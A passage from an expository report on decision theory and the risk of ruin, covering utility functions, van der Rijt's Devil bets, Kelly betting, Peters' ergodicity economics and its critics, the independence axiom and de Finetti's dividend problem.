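With the 60% coin, the payout has to exceed 2.78 times the agent's wealth if *g* = 0.5, and about 165 times if *g* = 0.9. The required payout goes to infinity as *g* approaches 1. When *g* is 1 or more, utility at zero wealth is minus infinity, so the agent refuses every all-or-nothing offer with any chance of loss.

These cautious agents behave as the strict claim requires, but treating ruin as infinitely bad violates the continuity axiom. An agent with logarithmic utility satisfies the axioms only if the outcomes it ranks exclude exactly zero wealth.

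If ruin leaves the logarithmic agent with even a little money, it will risk ruin for a large enough payout. If it starts with $100 and losing would leave it with $1, it accepts a 40% chance of ruin for any payout above $2,154. If losing would leave it with one cent, the payout must exceed $46,416. The agent with *g* = 2 is much more cautious because its utility also has an upper bound. If losing would leave it with $1, it refuses any risk of 1% or more, however large the payout.

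### Exponential, bounded and threshold utility

Exponential utility has the formula −e^(−*aw*), where *w* is wealth and a higher *a* means more aversion to risk. The table uses *a* = 0.01. Utility is −1 at zero wealth and rises towards a ceiling of 0. Snow derived this same family from a cap on the chance of ruin.

The exponential agent bets a fixed dollar amount, ln(*p*/*q*)/(2*a*). For the 60% coin, it bets about $20 whether it has $100 or $1,000, and if it has only $15, it bets all of it.

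Whether the agent accepts an all-or-nothing bet depends on its wealth. Below about $41, it accepts double-or-nothing on the coin. Above about $92, it refuses a 40% chance of ruin, whatever the payout. Even if winning raised its utility to the ceiling, the gamble's expected utility would be −0.4, which is less than the utility it already has.

The bounded function in the table, *w*/(*w* + 100), behaves similarly. It is the *g* = 2 function shifted by $100, so the agent bets as if it had another $100 that it could not lose. It stakes about 10% of the sum of its wealth and that extra $100, which means it stakes everything when it has less than about $11. It accepts double-or-nothing on the coin when it has less than $25, and refuses any gamble with a 40% chance of ruin once it has $150.

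The threshold agent wants only to reach $200. If it has $100 and one toss, it stakes everything, because a smaller bet can't get it to $200. If it can toss as often as it likes, it does far better with small bets. Staking $10 at a time, it reaches $200 before going broke about 98% of the time. Once it has $200, it refuses any bet that could take it below that amount.

Haghani and Dewey's cap created a similar target. In their simulations, players who always bet between 10% and 20% of their money reached the $250 cap about 95% of the time. Those who bet 5% or 40% reached it only about 70% of the time, because the first group often ran out of time and the second often ran out of money. Large bets can be the best way to reach a threshold when the odds are unfavourable or time is short. A later section discusses this strategy, called "bold play".

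### Leading an agent to ruin one bet at a time

The coin bets so far have come from a fixed set. Van der Rijt (2006), in *The ruin of Homo Oeconomicus*, asks what happens when someone with unlimited wealth designs the offers. In his story, the Devil offers a perfectly rational agent a 99.9% chance of multiplying its wealth by 100 and a 0.1% chance of losing everything. If the agent accepts and wins, the Devil offers the bet again. If it hesitates, the Devil raises the prize. The chance of losing is the same every time, so an agent that always accepts will eventually lose everything with probability 1.

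Van der Rijt proves that the Devil can always find a tempting prize if and only if the agent's utility is unbounded. Suppose the agent wins with probability *p* and ruin has utility zero. If utility has no ceiling, some prize always has more than 1/*p* times the agent's current utility, so the agent accepts. If utility has a ceiling *M*, no prize can tempt an agent whose utility has reached *pM*, because the gamble's expected utility is at most *pM*.

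Some agents will risk ruin for a small gain. One with power utility and *g* = 0.5 accepts the 0.1% risk of losing everything for a gain of just over 0.2% in wealth. After 5,000 such bets, it would have about a 0.7% chance of having anything left. Van der Rijt also shows that, for the whole endless sequence, the Devil need only offer an arbitrarily small gain in expected utility.

Van der Rijt's theorem depends on the assumption that utility is never negative and is zero at zero wealth. Logarithmic utility is unbounded above, but it is minus infinity at zero wealth, so a logarithmic agent refuses the Devil's first offer. The Devil can lead an agent to ruin in this way only if the agent's utility is unbounded above and finite at zero wealth. Among the agents in the table, only the linear one and the one with *g* = 0.5 meet both conditions.

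There is also a problem with van der Rijt's conclusion that the agent's "optimal strategy is guaranteed to leave him ruined". The expected utility of stopping after a given number of wins rises with that number, and he values the plan of never stopping at the limit of this series. But an agent that never stops is certain to end with nothing, so the plan has an expected utility of zero and is worse than refusing the first bet.

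The agent has no best plan, because waiting one more round would always improve on any stopping point. Van der Rijt discusses a similar puzzle by the philosopher John Pollock, in which a bottle of wine improves every day and so its owner never drinks it. In both cases each delay is an improvement, but endless delay is the worst plan. Van der Rijt correctly notes that his own case differs because the wine lover faces no risk of loss.

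An agent that chooses one bet at a time will still ruin itself. If it can instead commit to stopping after ten of the Devil's original bets, it has a 99% chance of ending up 10²⁰ times richer. The story therefore shows a serious danger in deciding bet by bet, but it does not refute the long-run claim, which concerns an agent's best policy.

A similar argument applies to whole societies. Suppose each generation can raise the value of everything to come by 1% at a 0.5% risk of extinction, and that extinction has a value of zero. Each generation that maximises expected value takes the gamble. After 1,000 generations the expected value is about 139 times as high, but the chance that anyone is alive is below 1%. A series of choices that each look reasonable could therefore make a society's extinction almost certain.

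The argument's weak point is the size of the gain. A technology that makes daily life 1% more pleasant for people now alive does not add 1% to the value of all present and future lives. Few inventions would therefore justify a 0.5% risk of extinction to a society that cares about its descendants. The argument has more force against a society that cares only about itself, because extinction would deprive it of little more than its own remaining years.

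### What a ceiling buys and what it costs

Van der Rijt concludes that economists should assume bounded utility. Suppose the agent whose utility is *w*/(*w* + 100) has $100 when the Devil approaches. It accepts the first bet and, if it wins, has $10,000. It accepts again and, if it wins, has $1,000,000 and a utility of 0.9999. It declines a third bet, because even an infinite prize would give it an expected utility of at most 0.999. The two bets together carry about a 0.2% risk of ruin.

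A ceiling on utility also limits the chance of ruin from any other series of bets. Suppose ruin has a utility of 0, the ceiling is 1, and an agent starts at 0.5. The agent accepts only bets that do not lower its expected utility, so its expected utility stays at 0.5 or more however many bets it takes. Since no outcome is worth more than 1, the agent must have at least a 50% chance of avoiding ruin. In general, when ruin has a utility of 0, the chance of avoiding it is at least the agent's starting utility divided by the ceiling.

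The guaranteed chance of survival is small if the ceiling on utility is high. To the objection that the Devil's game ignores the world's limited wealth, van der Rijt replies that such a limit would itself bound any ordinary utility function. But if the world held $500 trillion, a linear agent with $100 would have a guaranteed survival chance of only 1 in 5 trillion. That chance is enough to make the theorem inapplicable, but too small to be of practical use to the agent.

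A low ceiling protects the agent better but makes it indifferent to very large gains. Suppose *w* counts lives saved instead of dollars, and an agent with the same bounded function has saved a million people. It would refuse a 0.1% risk of undoing that work even for a 99.9% chance of saving everyone else on Earth. Most people would find that too cautious. If we raise the ceiling until the agent accepts, we weaken its protection against a series of similar bets.

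Van der Rijt worries more about economic theory, where many results assume that people always want more. Utility that peaks at some level of wealth would contradict this, so he lets utility rise for ever towards a ceiling it never reaches, as *w*/(*w* + 100) does. The agent still prefers more money to less, but it will risk less and less to get it.

### Measuring the fear of ruin

The economists Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz proposed a measure of how strongly an agent resists losing everything. Their 1977 "fear of ruin" index is

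*F*(*w*) = [*U*(*w*) − *U*(0)] / *U*′(*w*).

The index *F* divides the utility the agent would lose in ruin by *U*′(*w*), the utility of one more dollar, which converts the loss into money. Foncel and Treich interpret it as an insurance premium. To remove a small probability *p* of ruin, the agent would pay about *p* times *F*.

For a linear agent, the index *F* equals its wealth, so with $100 it would pay about 10 cents to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin. For power utility with *g* below 1, *F* is *w*/(1 − *g*), so at *g* = 0.5 the agent would pay about 20 cents. The exponential agent in the table would pay about 17 cents and the bounded agent about 20. For a power-utility agent with *g* of 1 or more, *F* is infinite, and the agent would pay anything short of its entire wealth.

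The exponential agent would pay far more to avoid ruin as it grows richer. With $1,000, it would pay about $314 to remove the same 1-in-1,000 chance, while the bounded agent would pay about $11 and the linear agent $1. The exponential agent's top few hundred dollars add so little to its utility that it would readily give them up to protect the rest.

Economists usually measure risk aversion with a different index, the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, which describes how an agent treats small gambles. Foncel and Treich prove that an agent with a higher Arrow-Pratt coefficient at every level of wealth also has more fear of ruin. They show that the reverse does not hold by constructing an agent that fears ruin more than another at every level of wealth but is less averse to small gambles at some levels. We therefore cannot reliably infer how an agent will treat ruin from how it treats small gambles.

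The fear of ruin also affects how well agents do against one another. In Foncel and Treich's account of bargaining, an agent that fears ruin more gets a worse deal, because it is less willing to risk the talks breaking down. In a model of armed conflict where the loser gets nothing, the side that fears ruin more invests more in weapons and is more likely to win.

### Different attitudes to ruin and to great wealth

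A single coefficient *g* fixes an agent's attitudes to both poverty and riches. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, allow these attitudes to differ. They study an investor who chooses an investment plan once, keeps it for a very long time, and cares about the expected utility of final wealth.

Over long periods, that expectation depends mostly on outcomes that almost never happen. Suppose a player starts with $25 and stakes 20% of their current wealth on each of 300 tosses of the 60% coin, with no cap on winnings. Haghani and Dewey calculate an average final wealth of about $3.2 million but a median of only about $10,500. The average comes mostly from runs with around 208 heads, which leave the player with about $900 million. Fewer than one run in a thousand has that many heads.

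Eden and colleagues show that an investor with *g* below 1 effectively plans for an improbably lucky run, while one with *g* above 1 plans for an improbably unlucky run. The investor plans for the typical run only when *g* = 1, the logarithmic case.

They then consider functions that are unbounded in both directions, such as

*U*(*w*) = *w* − 1/*w*.

When wealth is large, the 1/*w* term hardly matters and the investor's utility is nearly linear in wealth. When wealth is close to zero, the −1/*w* term dominates and the investor behaves as if *g* = 2. Over long horizons, the investor maximises expected wealth as long as the expected value of 1/*w*, which captures the investor's aversion to ruin, does not grow faster than expected wealth.

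Suppose the investor stakes a fixed share *f* of its wealth on each toss of the 60% coin. Each toss multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.2*f* and the expected value of 1/*w* by (1 − 0.2*f*)/(1 − *f*²). Over many tosses, the investor raises *f* until these two factors are equal, at about 37%. On a single toss with one unit of wealth, it would stake only about 20%, so it stakes more when the horizon is long. A linear investor would stake everything, and one with *g* = 2 would stake 10%.

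Eden and colleagues give an example in which an investor divides its wealth between cash, which loses 3% in every period, and a stock that gains 10% in 95% of periods and loses 80% in the rest. The investor puts about 87% in the stock. A linear investor would put in everything, and over a long period that would almost certainly pay off. An economist who saw only the usual growth in wealth would conclude that the first investor was indifferent to risk, and would be puzzled that it kept 13% in cash. It does so because of its attitude to a level of poverty that it will almost certainly never experience.

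The investor can do better by splitting its money at the start into two funds and never moving money between them. It puts one fund entirely in the stock and invests the other cautiously, so that a disaster in the first does not bring the investor close to ruin. In the example, this raises the long-run value of its investments from the equivalent of a guaranteed growth rate of about 4.3% per period to about 5.4%, the rate it could achieve if it knew in advance how many bad periods were coming.

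Even a bounded utility function can make an investor respond to vanishingly rare events. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether an investor should, and they leave open whether it is rational to maximise expected utility over very long horizons at all.

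## Whether repeated gambling obliges an agent to maximise long-run growth

An agent with logarithmic utility never stakes everything it has, while one with *g* = 0.5 will do so for a large enough prize. This report has so far treated that difference as a matter of taste, but Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, argues that the way an agent's wealth grows, much more than its taste, determines how it should bet. Under his approach, called "ergodicity economics", an agent whose gains and losses compound should bet as if it had logarithmic utility. If he is right, every rational agent in that position must refuse any bet that carries a chance of losing everything.

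### One gambler over time and many gamblers at once

*The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) considers a repeated bet on a fair coin, in which heads adds 50% to a gambler's wealth and tails removes 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, the average of the two outcomes. But a gambler who plays for a long time sees about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Wealth therefore typically shrinks by 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

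Suppose many gamblers each start with $100 and play 100 rounds. On average they finish with about $13,150, but the median gambler finishes with 52 cents, and only about 14% make a profit. A few extremely lucky gamblers account for most of the average.

The average would be a better guide if the gamblers shared their money. If just three gamblers with separate coins pooled their wealth and split it equally after every round, they would typically grow richer by about 1.6% a round. A single gambler cannot share in the wealth he would have had with better luck, but he can hold some money back. If he stakes only a quarter of his wealth each round, the Kelly stake for this game, his wealth typically grows by about 0.6% a round.

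A quantity is ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value, which is an average over all possible outcomes. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, but the change in the logarithm of wealth is. Both its time average and its expected value are about −0.05 a round.

### How Peters chooses what to maximise

In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) propose that rationality should mean maximising the growth of wealth over time. To measure growth, Peters looks for a function *v*(*x*) of wealth *x* that would rise at a steady rate if chance played no part. A salary adds the same number of dollars every month, so *v*(*x*) = *x*. A savings account adds the same percentage, so *v*(*x*) = ln *x*. If wealth grew as the square of time, *v*(*x*) would be √*x*.

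The agent then takes the gamble with the highest expected change in *v* per unit of time. Because changes in *v* are ergodic, *v* will almost certainly grow at this expected rate if the agent repeats the gamble for long enough.

The function *v* plays the same mathematical role as a utility function, and Peters acknowledges that the equations can be identical. But he derives *v* from the agent's circumstances instead of its preferences, so the same person would appear more cautious when betting shares of their wealth than when betting fixed sums.

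In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction. Each participant received about $150 and made 312 choices between gambles that could add or subtract fixed sums. The same people then received another $150 and made 312 choices between gambles that could raise or lower their wealth by a percentage. Their choices fitted a roughly linear utility function for the fixed sums and a roughly logarithmic one for the percentages, as Peters expected.

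Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, dispute the analysis because it treats each choice as if it were the only one, although the payment depended on the combined result of ten rounds drawn at random. They add that percentages are harder to calculate with than fixed sums, which could itself make people more cautious. In any case, the experiment concerns how people bet, and the claim that rationality requires maximising growth needs a different kind of support.

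### What maximising growth implies about ruin

If wealth compounds, an agent that maximises growth refuses any gamble with a chance of total loss, as an agent with logarithmic utility does. This makes sense for an agent that expects to repeat the gamble for ever, since no percentage gain can rebuild a fortune from zero. If rationality required agents to maximise growth, both the strict claim and the long-run claim would hold for compounding gambles. Peters had a similar idea in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), where he complained that people can justify reckless behaviour by abusing their freedom to choose a utility function.

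For gambles over fixed sums, however, Peters's rule makes the agent indifferent to risk, which can be reckless too. Suppose an agent has $100 and can bet repeatedly at even money on the 60% coin, but must choose a stake of $10 or $100 and keep to it. The smaller stake gains $2 a round on average and the larger one $20, so the growth-maximiser chooses $100. By Snow's formula, the agent then has a two-thirds chance of going broke, compared with about 1.7% for the $10 stake.

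The rule fails here because it assumes wealth can fall below zero and recover, as if the agent had unlimited credit. A defender can reply that the process is no longer purely additive if a broke agent has to stop. Peters and Gell-Mann call additive gambles very unrealistic, but accept the linear rule as an approximation when the sums are small compared with the agent's wealth.

That is a fair reply, but it leaves the agent without a rule for choosing its stake. With the $100 stake, its long-run growth is $20 a round with probability 1/3 and zero with probability 2/3. No single growth rate is almost certain, so the agent has nothing to maximise in Peters's sense. An expected-utility maximiser can still compare the two stakes, but only because its preferences determine how bad ruin would be.

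### Almost certainly richer, but not better off in expectation

Paul Samuelson accepted in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979) that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth will, over a long enough period, almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows a different strategy. His objection, set out in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), is that the strategy most likely to leave an agent richer need not have the highest expected utility.

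Over 1,000 tosses of the 60% coin, the Kelly bettor, which stakes 20% of its wealth each time, has about a 99.9% chance of finishing richer than the agent with *g* = 0.5, which stakes about 38%. Yet by the second agent's utility function, staking 38% has about 108 times the expected utility of staking 20%, because the 0.1% of cases in which it finishes richer include enormous fortunes.

However long the game is, the agent with *g* = 0.5 values staking 38% as much as a guaranteed growth rate of 4% a toss, and staking 20% only as much as a guaranteed 3%. Samuelson shows that the Kelly rule is suboptimal for every power utility function except the logarithm, no matter how many rounds remain. His earlier *Risk and Uncertainty: A Fallacy of Large Numbers* (1963) criticises a similar mistake, made by people who refuse a single favourable bet but accept a long series of them because they think repetition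 makes a gain almost certain.

Eden and colleagues describe the disagreement differently. Over a long horizon, an investor with power utility bets like a Kelly bettor who has the odds wrong. The agent with *g* = 0.5 stakes what a Kelly bettor would if the coin landed heads 69% of the time, and the agent with *g* = 2 stakes what a Kelly bettor would if it landed heads 55% of the time. Both agents know the true figure is 60%, but the first plans for an unusually lucky run and the second for an unlucky one.

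More cautious agents have the opposite complaint, that the Kelly rule is too risky. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the rule as a practical tool but accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. In his simulation, an investor with $1,000 makes 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% on the amount staked. Over 1,000 runs, Kelly betting left a median of about $17,300, but 13% of runs made no profit and the worst left $18. Staking half as much left a median of about $8,000, with fewer than 5% of runs making no profit and a worst result of $145. An investor who prefers the smaller stakes gives up some growth for more security, which need not be a mistake.

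Ziemba also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz on what the Kelly rule achieves. With probability 1, the Kelly investor eventually moves permanently ahead of a rival with a lower growth rate, so it is reasonable to say that the Kelly investor does better in the long run. Markowitz adds that this does not mean someone with a finite life and bills to pay should invest that way. Nobody knows in advance when the lead will become permanent, and that may be after the money is needed.

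Samuelson finds that if utility has a ceiling and is finite at zero wealth, no fixed share of wealth is the best stake throughout the game. The best strategy is usually riskier than the Kelly rule when the agent is poor and less risky when it is rich.

### Half a cent for certain or a 99.9% chance of $10 million

Doctor and colleagues criticise the growth rule using gambles that compound, the case where it should be strongest. Suppose an agent has $10,000 and must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. The first is certain to reduce its wealth to half a cent. The second gives it a 99.9% chance of $10 million and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Because the second process could end in total loss, its expected growth rate is minus infinity, so a growth-maximiser chooses the first.

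They also give a version in which wealth never reaches zero. The safe process divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. The risky one multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. The chance of three good rounds is about 99.97%. Measured in powers of ten, the safe process grows by −3 a round, and the risky one by

0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000 = −19.0001.

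The growth-maximiser again prefers to lose almost everything for certain.

Its ranking would be sensible if the agent had to repeat the process for ever, because about once in 10,000 rounds the risky process destroys far more than all the good rounds have built up. But three rounds will almost certainly not include that disaster. Doctor and colleagues point out that the numbers can be adjusted to give an equally extreme example for any finite number of rounds, which counters the possible defence that three rounds are too few for a theory of long-run growth.

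Peters and Gell-Mann grant that their methods offer little insight into one-off gambles, but they regard such gambles as unusual because nearly every gamble affects what an agent can do afterwards. Someone who loses a house, for example, cannot bet it again. This is a good reason to take later opportunities into account, but an agent can do that without maximising growth. The break-even formula already takes them into account, because *V* includes the value of the agent's whole future.

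Peters objects, more basically, that expected utility averages over parallel universes the agent will never visit. Doctor and colleagues reply that nobody has to receive the average. Anyone who decides under uncertainty considers outcomes that will never happen, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof doesn't involve large groups of gamblers or long runs.

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, likewise argue that Peters and his colleagues misunderstand utility theory, and that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty must include psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in their *Reply*, reject Ford and Kay's claim that ergodicity economics applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains. Even if Hulme and colleagues are right, Samuelson's objection stands, because he accepts that the uncertainty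 is real and asks only what the agent wants.

### Dropping the independence axiom

In *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Kendiukhov (2026) defends growth-maximisers in a different way. He argues that they violate independence but are not irrational for doing so. He compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians spent two thousand years trying to derive from the other postulates before János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky built a consistent geometry without it.

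The best argument for independence, in Kendiukhov's view, comes from a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. It shows that an agent must satisfy independence if it meets two conditions:

- Dynamic consistency: the agent carries out the plans it makes.
- Consequentialism: at each point, the agent's choice depends only on what can still happen. (This has nothing to do with the ethical theory of the same name.)

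The online essay *The Allais Paradox* shows how an agent can lose money by violating independence. Suppose an agent prefers $24,000 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. Mixing a 66% chance of nothing into each of the first two options produces the other two, so these preferences violate independence.

At noon, someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends without a prize if the die shows more than 34. Otherwise, a switch, which starts at A, determines what the agent gets five minutes later. Setting A pays $24,000, and setting B gives a 33/34 chance of $27,000. Before noon, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to B, because it prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. If the die shows 34 or less, the agent pays another penny to move the switch back to A, because A now guarantees $24,000.

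Kendiukhov points out that the agent loses the second penny only because it abandons its plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls an agent "resolute" if it chooses the best overall plan at the start and carries it out without reconsidering. A resolute agent moves the switch to B and leaves it there. It gives up consequentialism but keeps dynamic consistency. Kendiukhov concludes that independence is sufficient, but not necessary, to protect an agent from money pumps.

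Kendiukhov originally offered sophisticated choice as a second way to escape. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would move the switch back, so it never pays the first penny. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that such an agent can still pay for something it could have kept for free. Suppose the switch starts at B. Before noon, the agent wants B but knows that it will later pay to change to A, so it pays a penny to lock the switch, even though it could have had B for free by leaving the switch alone. Kendiukhov accepted the objection and amended his essay, so his case now depends on resolute choice.

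Kendiukhov describes two packages to show why an agent might want to violate independence. Each has a 90% chance of the same outcome C. In the remaining 10% of cases, one package gives an even chance of doubling or halving the agent's wealth, and the other gives a sure $5,000. He argues that if C is $1 million, it serves as a safety net and the agent can take the risky package, but if C is nothing, the agent should choose the safe one. A commenter replied that C cannot serve as a safety net, because the agent can lose half its wealth only in the cases where it does not get C.

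### Gustafsson's dilemma

Thornley also raised a dilemma for resolute choice, taken from Gustafsson's book on money pumps. After a favourable roll of the die, the resolute agent has to leave the switch at B. If it would now rather have the certain $24,000, it is acting against its preferences, which seems irrational by its own standards. If its preferences have changed and it now wants B, it is no longer the kind of agent that resolute choice was supposed to defend.

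Kendiukhov answers that a growth-maximiser avoids both problems. At every point, it prefers the strategy that maximises growth over its whole trajectory. It never acts against this preference or changes it.

This is true of an agent whose gains compound, but that agent does not need to be resolute. A Kelly bettor that reconsiders before every toss will find the same stake best each time. One commenter made the general point that agents who satisfy independence also stick to their plans. Kendiukhov would need an example in which a growth-maximiser keeps to a plan it would reject if it looked only at its remaining options. Another commenter noted that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would place the same compounding bets.

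Kendiukhov replies that when gambles do not compound, the growth-maximiser is indifferent to risk while the logarithmic agent is still cautious. He adds that mixing in a common outcome can change which rule the growth-maximiser uses. Suppose the agent faces a process C if a coin lands tails, and chooses between gambles A and B if it lands heads. If C compounds, the agent may treat the whole package as compounding and plan to choose A, but if C adds fixed sums, it may plan to choose B. Its preference between A and B then depends on C, which violates independence.

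But Gustafsson's dilemma arises again in this example. Once the coin has landed heads, C can no longer happen. If A and B are both gambles over fixed sums, an agent that considered only what could still happen would now use the linear rule and might prefer B. An agent sticks to A only if it still cares about a process it will never face.

Kendiukhov thinks that a rational agent may do this, because its preferences can concern the whole plan, including the parts that chance has ruled out. A commenter objected that such an agent rejects an option that would better satisfy its preferences in its actual situation. They disagree about whether events that could have happened, but did not, can count as reasons. Neither has shown that the other's position is incoherent.

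### Whether growth-maximising is permitted or required

Even if Kendiukhov is right about resolute choice, his argument shows only that maximising growth is permissible. A resolute agent is safe from money pumps because a trader cannot tempt it to abandon its plan halfway through. This is true whether the plan is to maximise expected wealth, the chance of reaching $200 or something unrelated to money. Immunity to money pumps therefore gives no reason to prefer growth to any other aim.

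Kendiukhov uses the mathematics of compounding to argue that an agent is required, not just permitted, to maximise long-run growth. He says that repeated percentage gains and losses multiply as a matter of arithmetic, and that after enough rounds the Kelly bettor is almost certainly richer than someone who bets everything each time. Samuelson accepted both points. They describe what will happen to the agent's wealth, but the agent's choice also depends on how much it cares about the typical result compared with unlikely ones.

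A sensible goal can conflict with maximising long-run growth. One commenter gives the example of someone who has $1, needs $2 to buy something, and can get more money only by betting on Peters's coin, which increases the player's money by 50% or reduces it by 40% on each flip. The growth rate is negative, so a growth-maximiser would refuse to play. But a player who stops on reaching $2 has a better than even chance of getting there, provided the game allows fractions of a cent. Playing is clearly better for someone who has no use for $1.

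An agent that wants to maximise the growth of compounding wealth can usually do so without giving up independence. It only needs logarithmic utility, if we set aside outcomes of exactly zero wealth. Giving up independence becomes an issue for an agent that changes its rule with the type of gamble, as Peters recommends. Even if rationality does not require agents to maximise growth, those that do might outcompete others. Kendiukhov has explored this possibility in an evolutionary simulation, described in the next section.

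### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of rational agents, rejects independence for a related reason. In a 2022 comment that Kendiukhov quotes, Garrabrant writes that every argument for expected utility he knows of rests on the assumption that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it learns that it is not in them, which he thinks is a mistake.

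Garrabrant's alternative, "geometric rationality", uses geometric averages in some places where expected utility theory uses ordinary ones, so it multiplies where the standard theory adds. Suppose a parent has one car to give to one of two children, and scores each plan by multiplying the children's chances of getting it. Giving the car to either child outright scores 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing a coin scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the parent prefers the coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either.

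An agent that took a geometric average of the values of its possible futures would refuse any chance of a future it valued at zero, just as a Kelly bettor refuses any chance of having no money. Whether the agent avoids ruin therefore depends on which futures it values at zero. A foundation that spends its last dollar on eradicating a disease, for example, has no reason to value the resulting future at zero.

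## Best plans in economics that end in certain ruin

The long-run claim is that a rational agent never follows a policy that makes eventual ruin certain. Van der Rijt's story of the Devil did not refute it, because an agent that faces endless tempting bets has no best policy. Economists who study dividends have a better test case, a firm that is certain to fail under its owner's best policy.

### De Finetti's dividend problem

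In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti asked how an insurance company should divide its profits between dividends and reserves. A company that never pays dividends is safest, but its shareholders get nothing. According to *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* (2008), de Finetti argued that the company should maximise the expected sum of discounted dividends until ruin. He proved that if capital moves up or down by one unit at a time, an optimal policy is to fix a level of reserves and pay out everything above it.

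Suppose a firm starts with capital of 1. In each period its capital rises by 1 with probability 0.6 or falls by 1 with probability 0.4, and the firm closes for good when its capital reaches zero. The owner cares only about dividends and has a discount factor of 0.9.

If the owner keeps a reserve of 1, a good period produces a dividend of 1 and leaves the firm where it started, while a bad period closes it. The value *V* of the firm therefore satisfies

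*V* = 0.9 × 0.6 × (1 + *V*),

which gives *V* = 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17. Closing the firm at once and taking out the capital would be worth only 1. Building up a reserve of 2 before paying anything would be worth about 1.10.

To check that no other policy does better, suppose the firm has capital of 2. Paying out 1 and keeping 1 is worth 1 + 1.17 = 2.17. Keeping everything for one more period and then returning to the policy is worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 3.17 + 0.4 × 1.17), or about 2.14. The advantage of paying out immediately grows with capital, so the owner should never hold more than 1.

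This firm has a 40% chance of closing in every period. It lasts 1/0.4 = 2.5 periods on average, and its chance of lasting *n* periods is 0.6^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. If the owner never took a dividend, the firm would survive forever with probability 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 1/3, but it would be worth nothing to him. He is a coherent agent because he ranks policies by the expected value of a definite quantity. He has a safer policy available but does better by his own preferences if he chooses certain ruin, so the long-run claim is false.

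The claim is only narrowly false, though. Suppose the owner follows the best policy for five periods and then, if the firm is still open, never takes another dividend. He gives up about 4.6% of the firm's value and gains a 2.6% chance that it survives for ever. If he switches after *n* periods, the value he gives up shrinks in proportion to 0.54^*n*, while the chance of permanent survival shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 0.6^*n*. So if he placed any undiscounted value on the firm's surviving for ever, however small, some plan of this kind would beat the fixed reserve. A plan that ends in certain ruin is best for him only because discounting gives no weight to the infinitely distant future.

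### More patient owners

A patient owner loses less by waiting for dividends, and so keeps a larger reserve.

| Discount factor | Best reserve | Value at capital 1 | Average life from capital 1 | Average life from a full reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.17 | 2.5 periods | 2.5 periods |
| 0.99 | 9 | 5.38 | 187 periods | 517 periods |
| 0.999 | 21 | 61.4 | about 24,900 periods | about 74,700 periods |

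The averages for firms that start with capital of 1 are a little misleading. With a target of 9 or 21, about two thirds of these firms fail before they fill the reserve, and the rest usually last a very long time.

As the discount factor approaches 1, each tenfold cut in the owner's impatience adds about 11 units to the best reserve and makes a firm with a full reserve last roughly a hundred times as long. But ruin remains certain at every discount factor below 1. Borch shows in *The Optimal Management Policy of an Insurance Company* that, for the same kind of firm, any finite reserve, however large, leads to ruin with probability 1.

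At a discount factor of exactly 1, many policies have an infinite expected sum of dividends, so the owner needs another way to compare them. If he uses the average dividend per period over the infinite future, every policy of keeping a fixed reserve scores zero, because the firm eventually fails and pays nothing from then on. A policy that pays out a little less than the firm earns on average has a chance of scoring above zero. The long-run claim is true of this owner, but the axioms of coherence do not require anyone to value dividends this way.

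According to Borch, most actuaries accept that their companies' policies must ultimately lead to bankruptcy. They often add that it hardly matters if a company is virtually certain to close within 10,000 years. He suggests asking when ruin is likely to come instead of whether it will. In one of his examples, raising the reserve from 4 to 5 barely changes the company's value but increases its expected life from 35 periods to 50. An insurer that cared even slightly about staying in business would choose the larger reserve, and Borch thinks that many do care.

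### Dutta and Radner's general result

The example depends on very simple earnings and gives the owner no choice about risk. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) prove a similar result for a much wider class of firms. In their model, an entrepreneur chooses from a menu of projects that differ in average earnings and risk. The firm's capital rises and falls continuously with its earnings, and the entrepreneur can withdraw money at any time. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero.

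The entrepreneur maximises the expected discounted sum of withdrawals, which Dutta and Radner regard as the firm's profit. They considered using earnings instead, but an entrepreneur who maximised discounted earnings would never take any money out, so the investors would never get a return.

The result rests mainly on three assumptions:

- Some project with positive average earnings is available at every level of capital.
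- Every project carries some risk.
- Returns decrease, in the sense that an extra dollar of capital raises the highest available average earnings by less than the interest on a dollar.

They also assume that the value of the firm changes smoothly with its capital.

The proof begins by comparing withdrawing a dollar with leaving it in the firm. A withdrawn dollar is worth exactly 1. A dollar left in the firm protects it against a run of losses, which is worth a lot when capital is low and less as capital grows. Because returns decrease, there is a finite level of capital at which a retained dollar is also worth exactly 1. Above that level, the entrepreneur does better to withdraw the excess.

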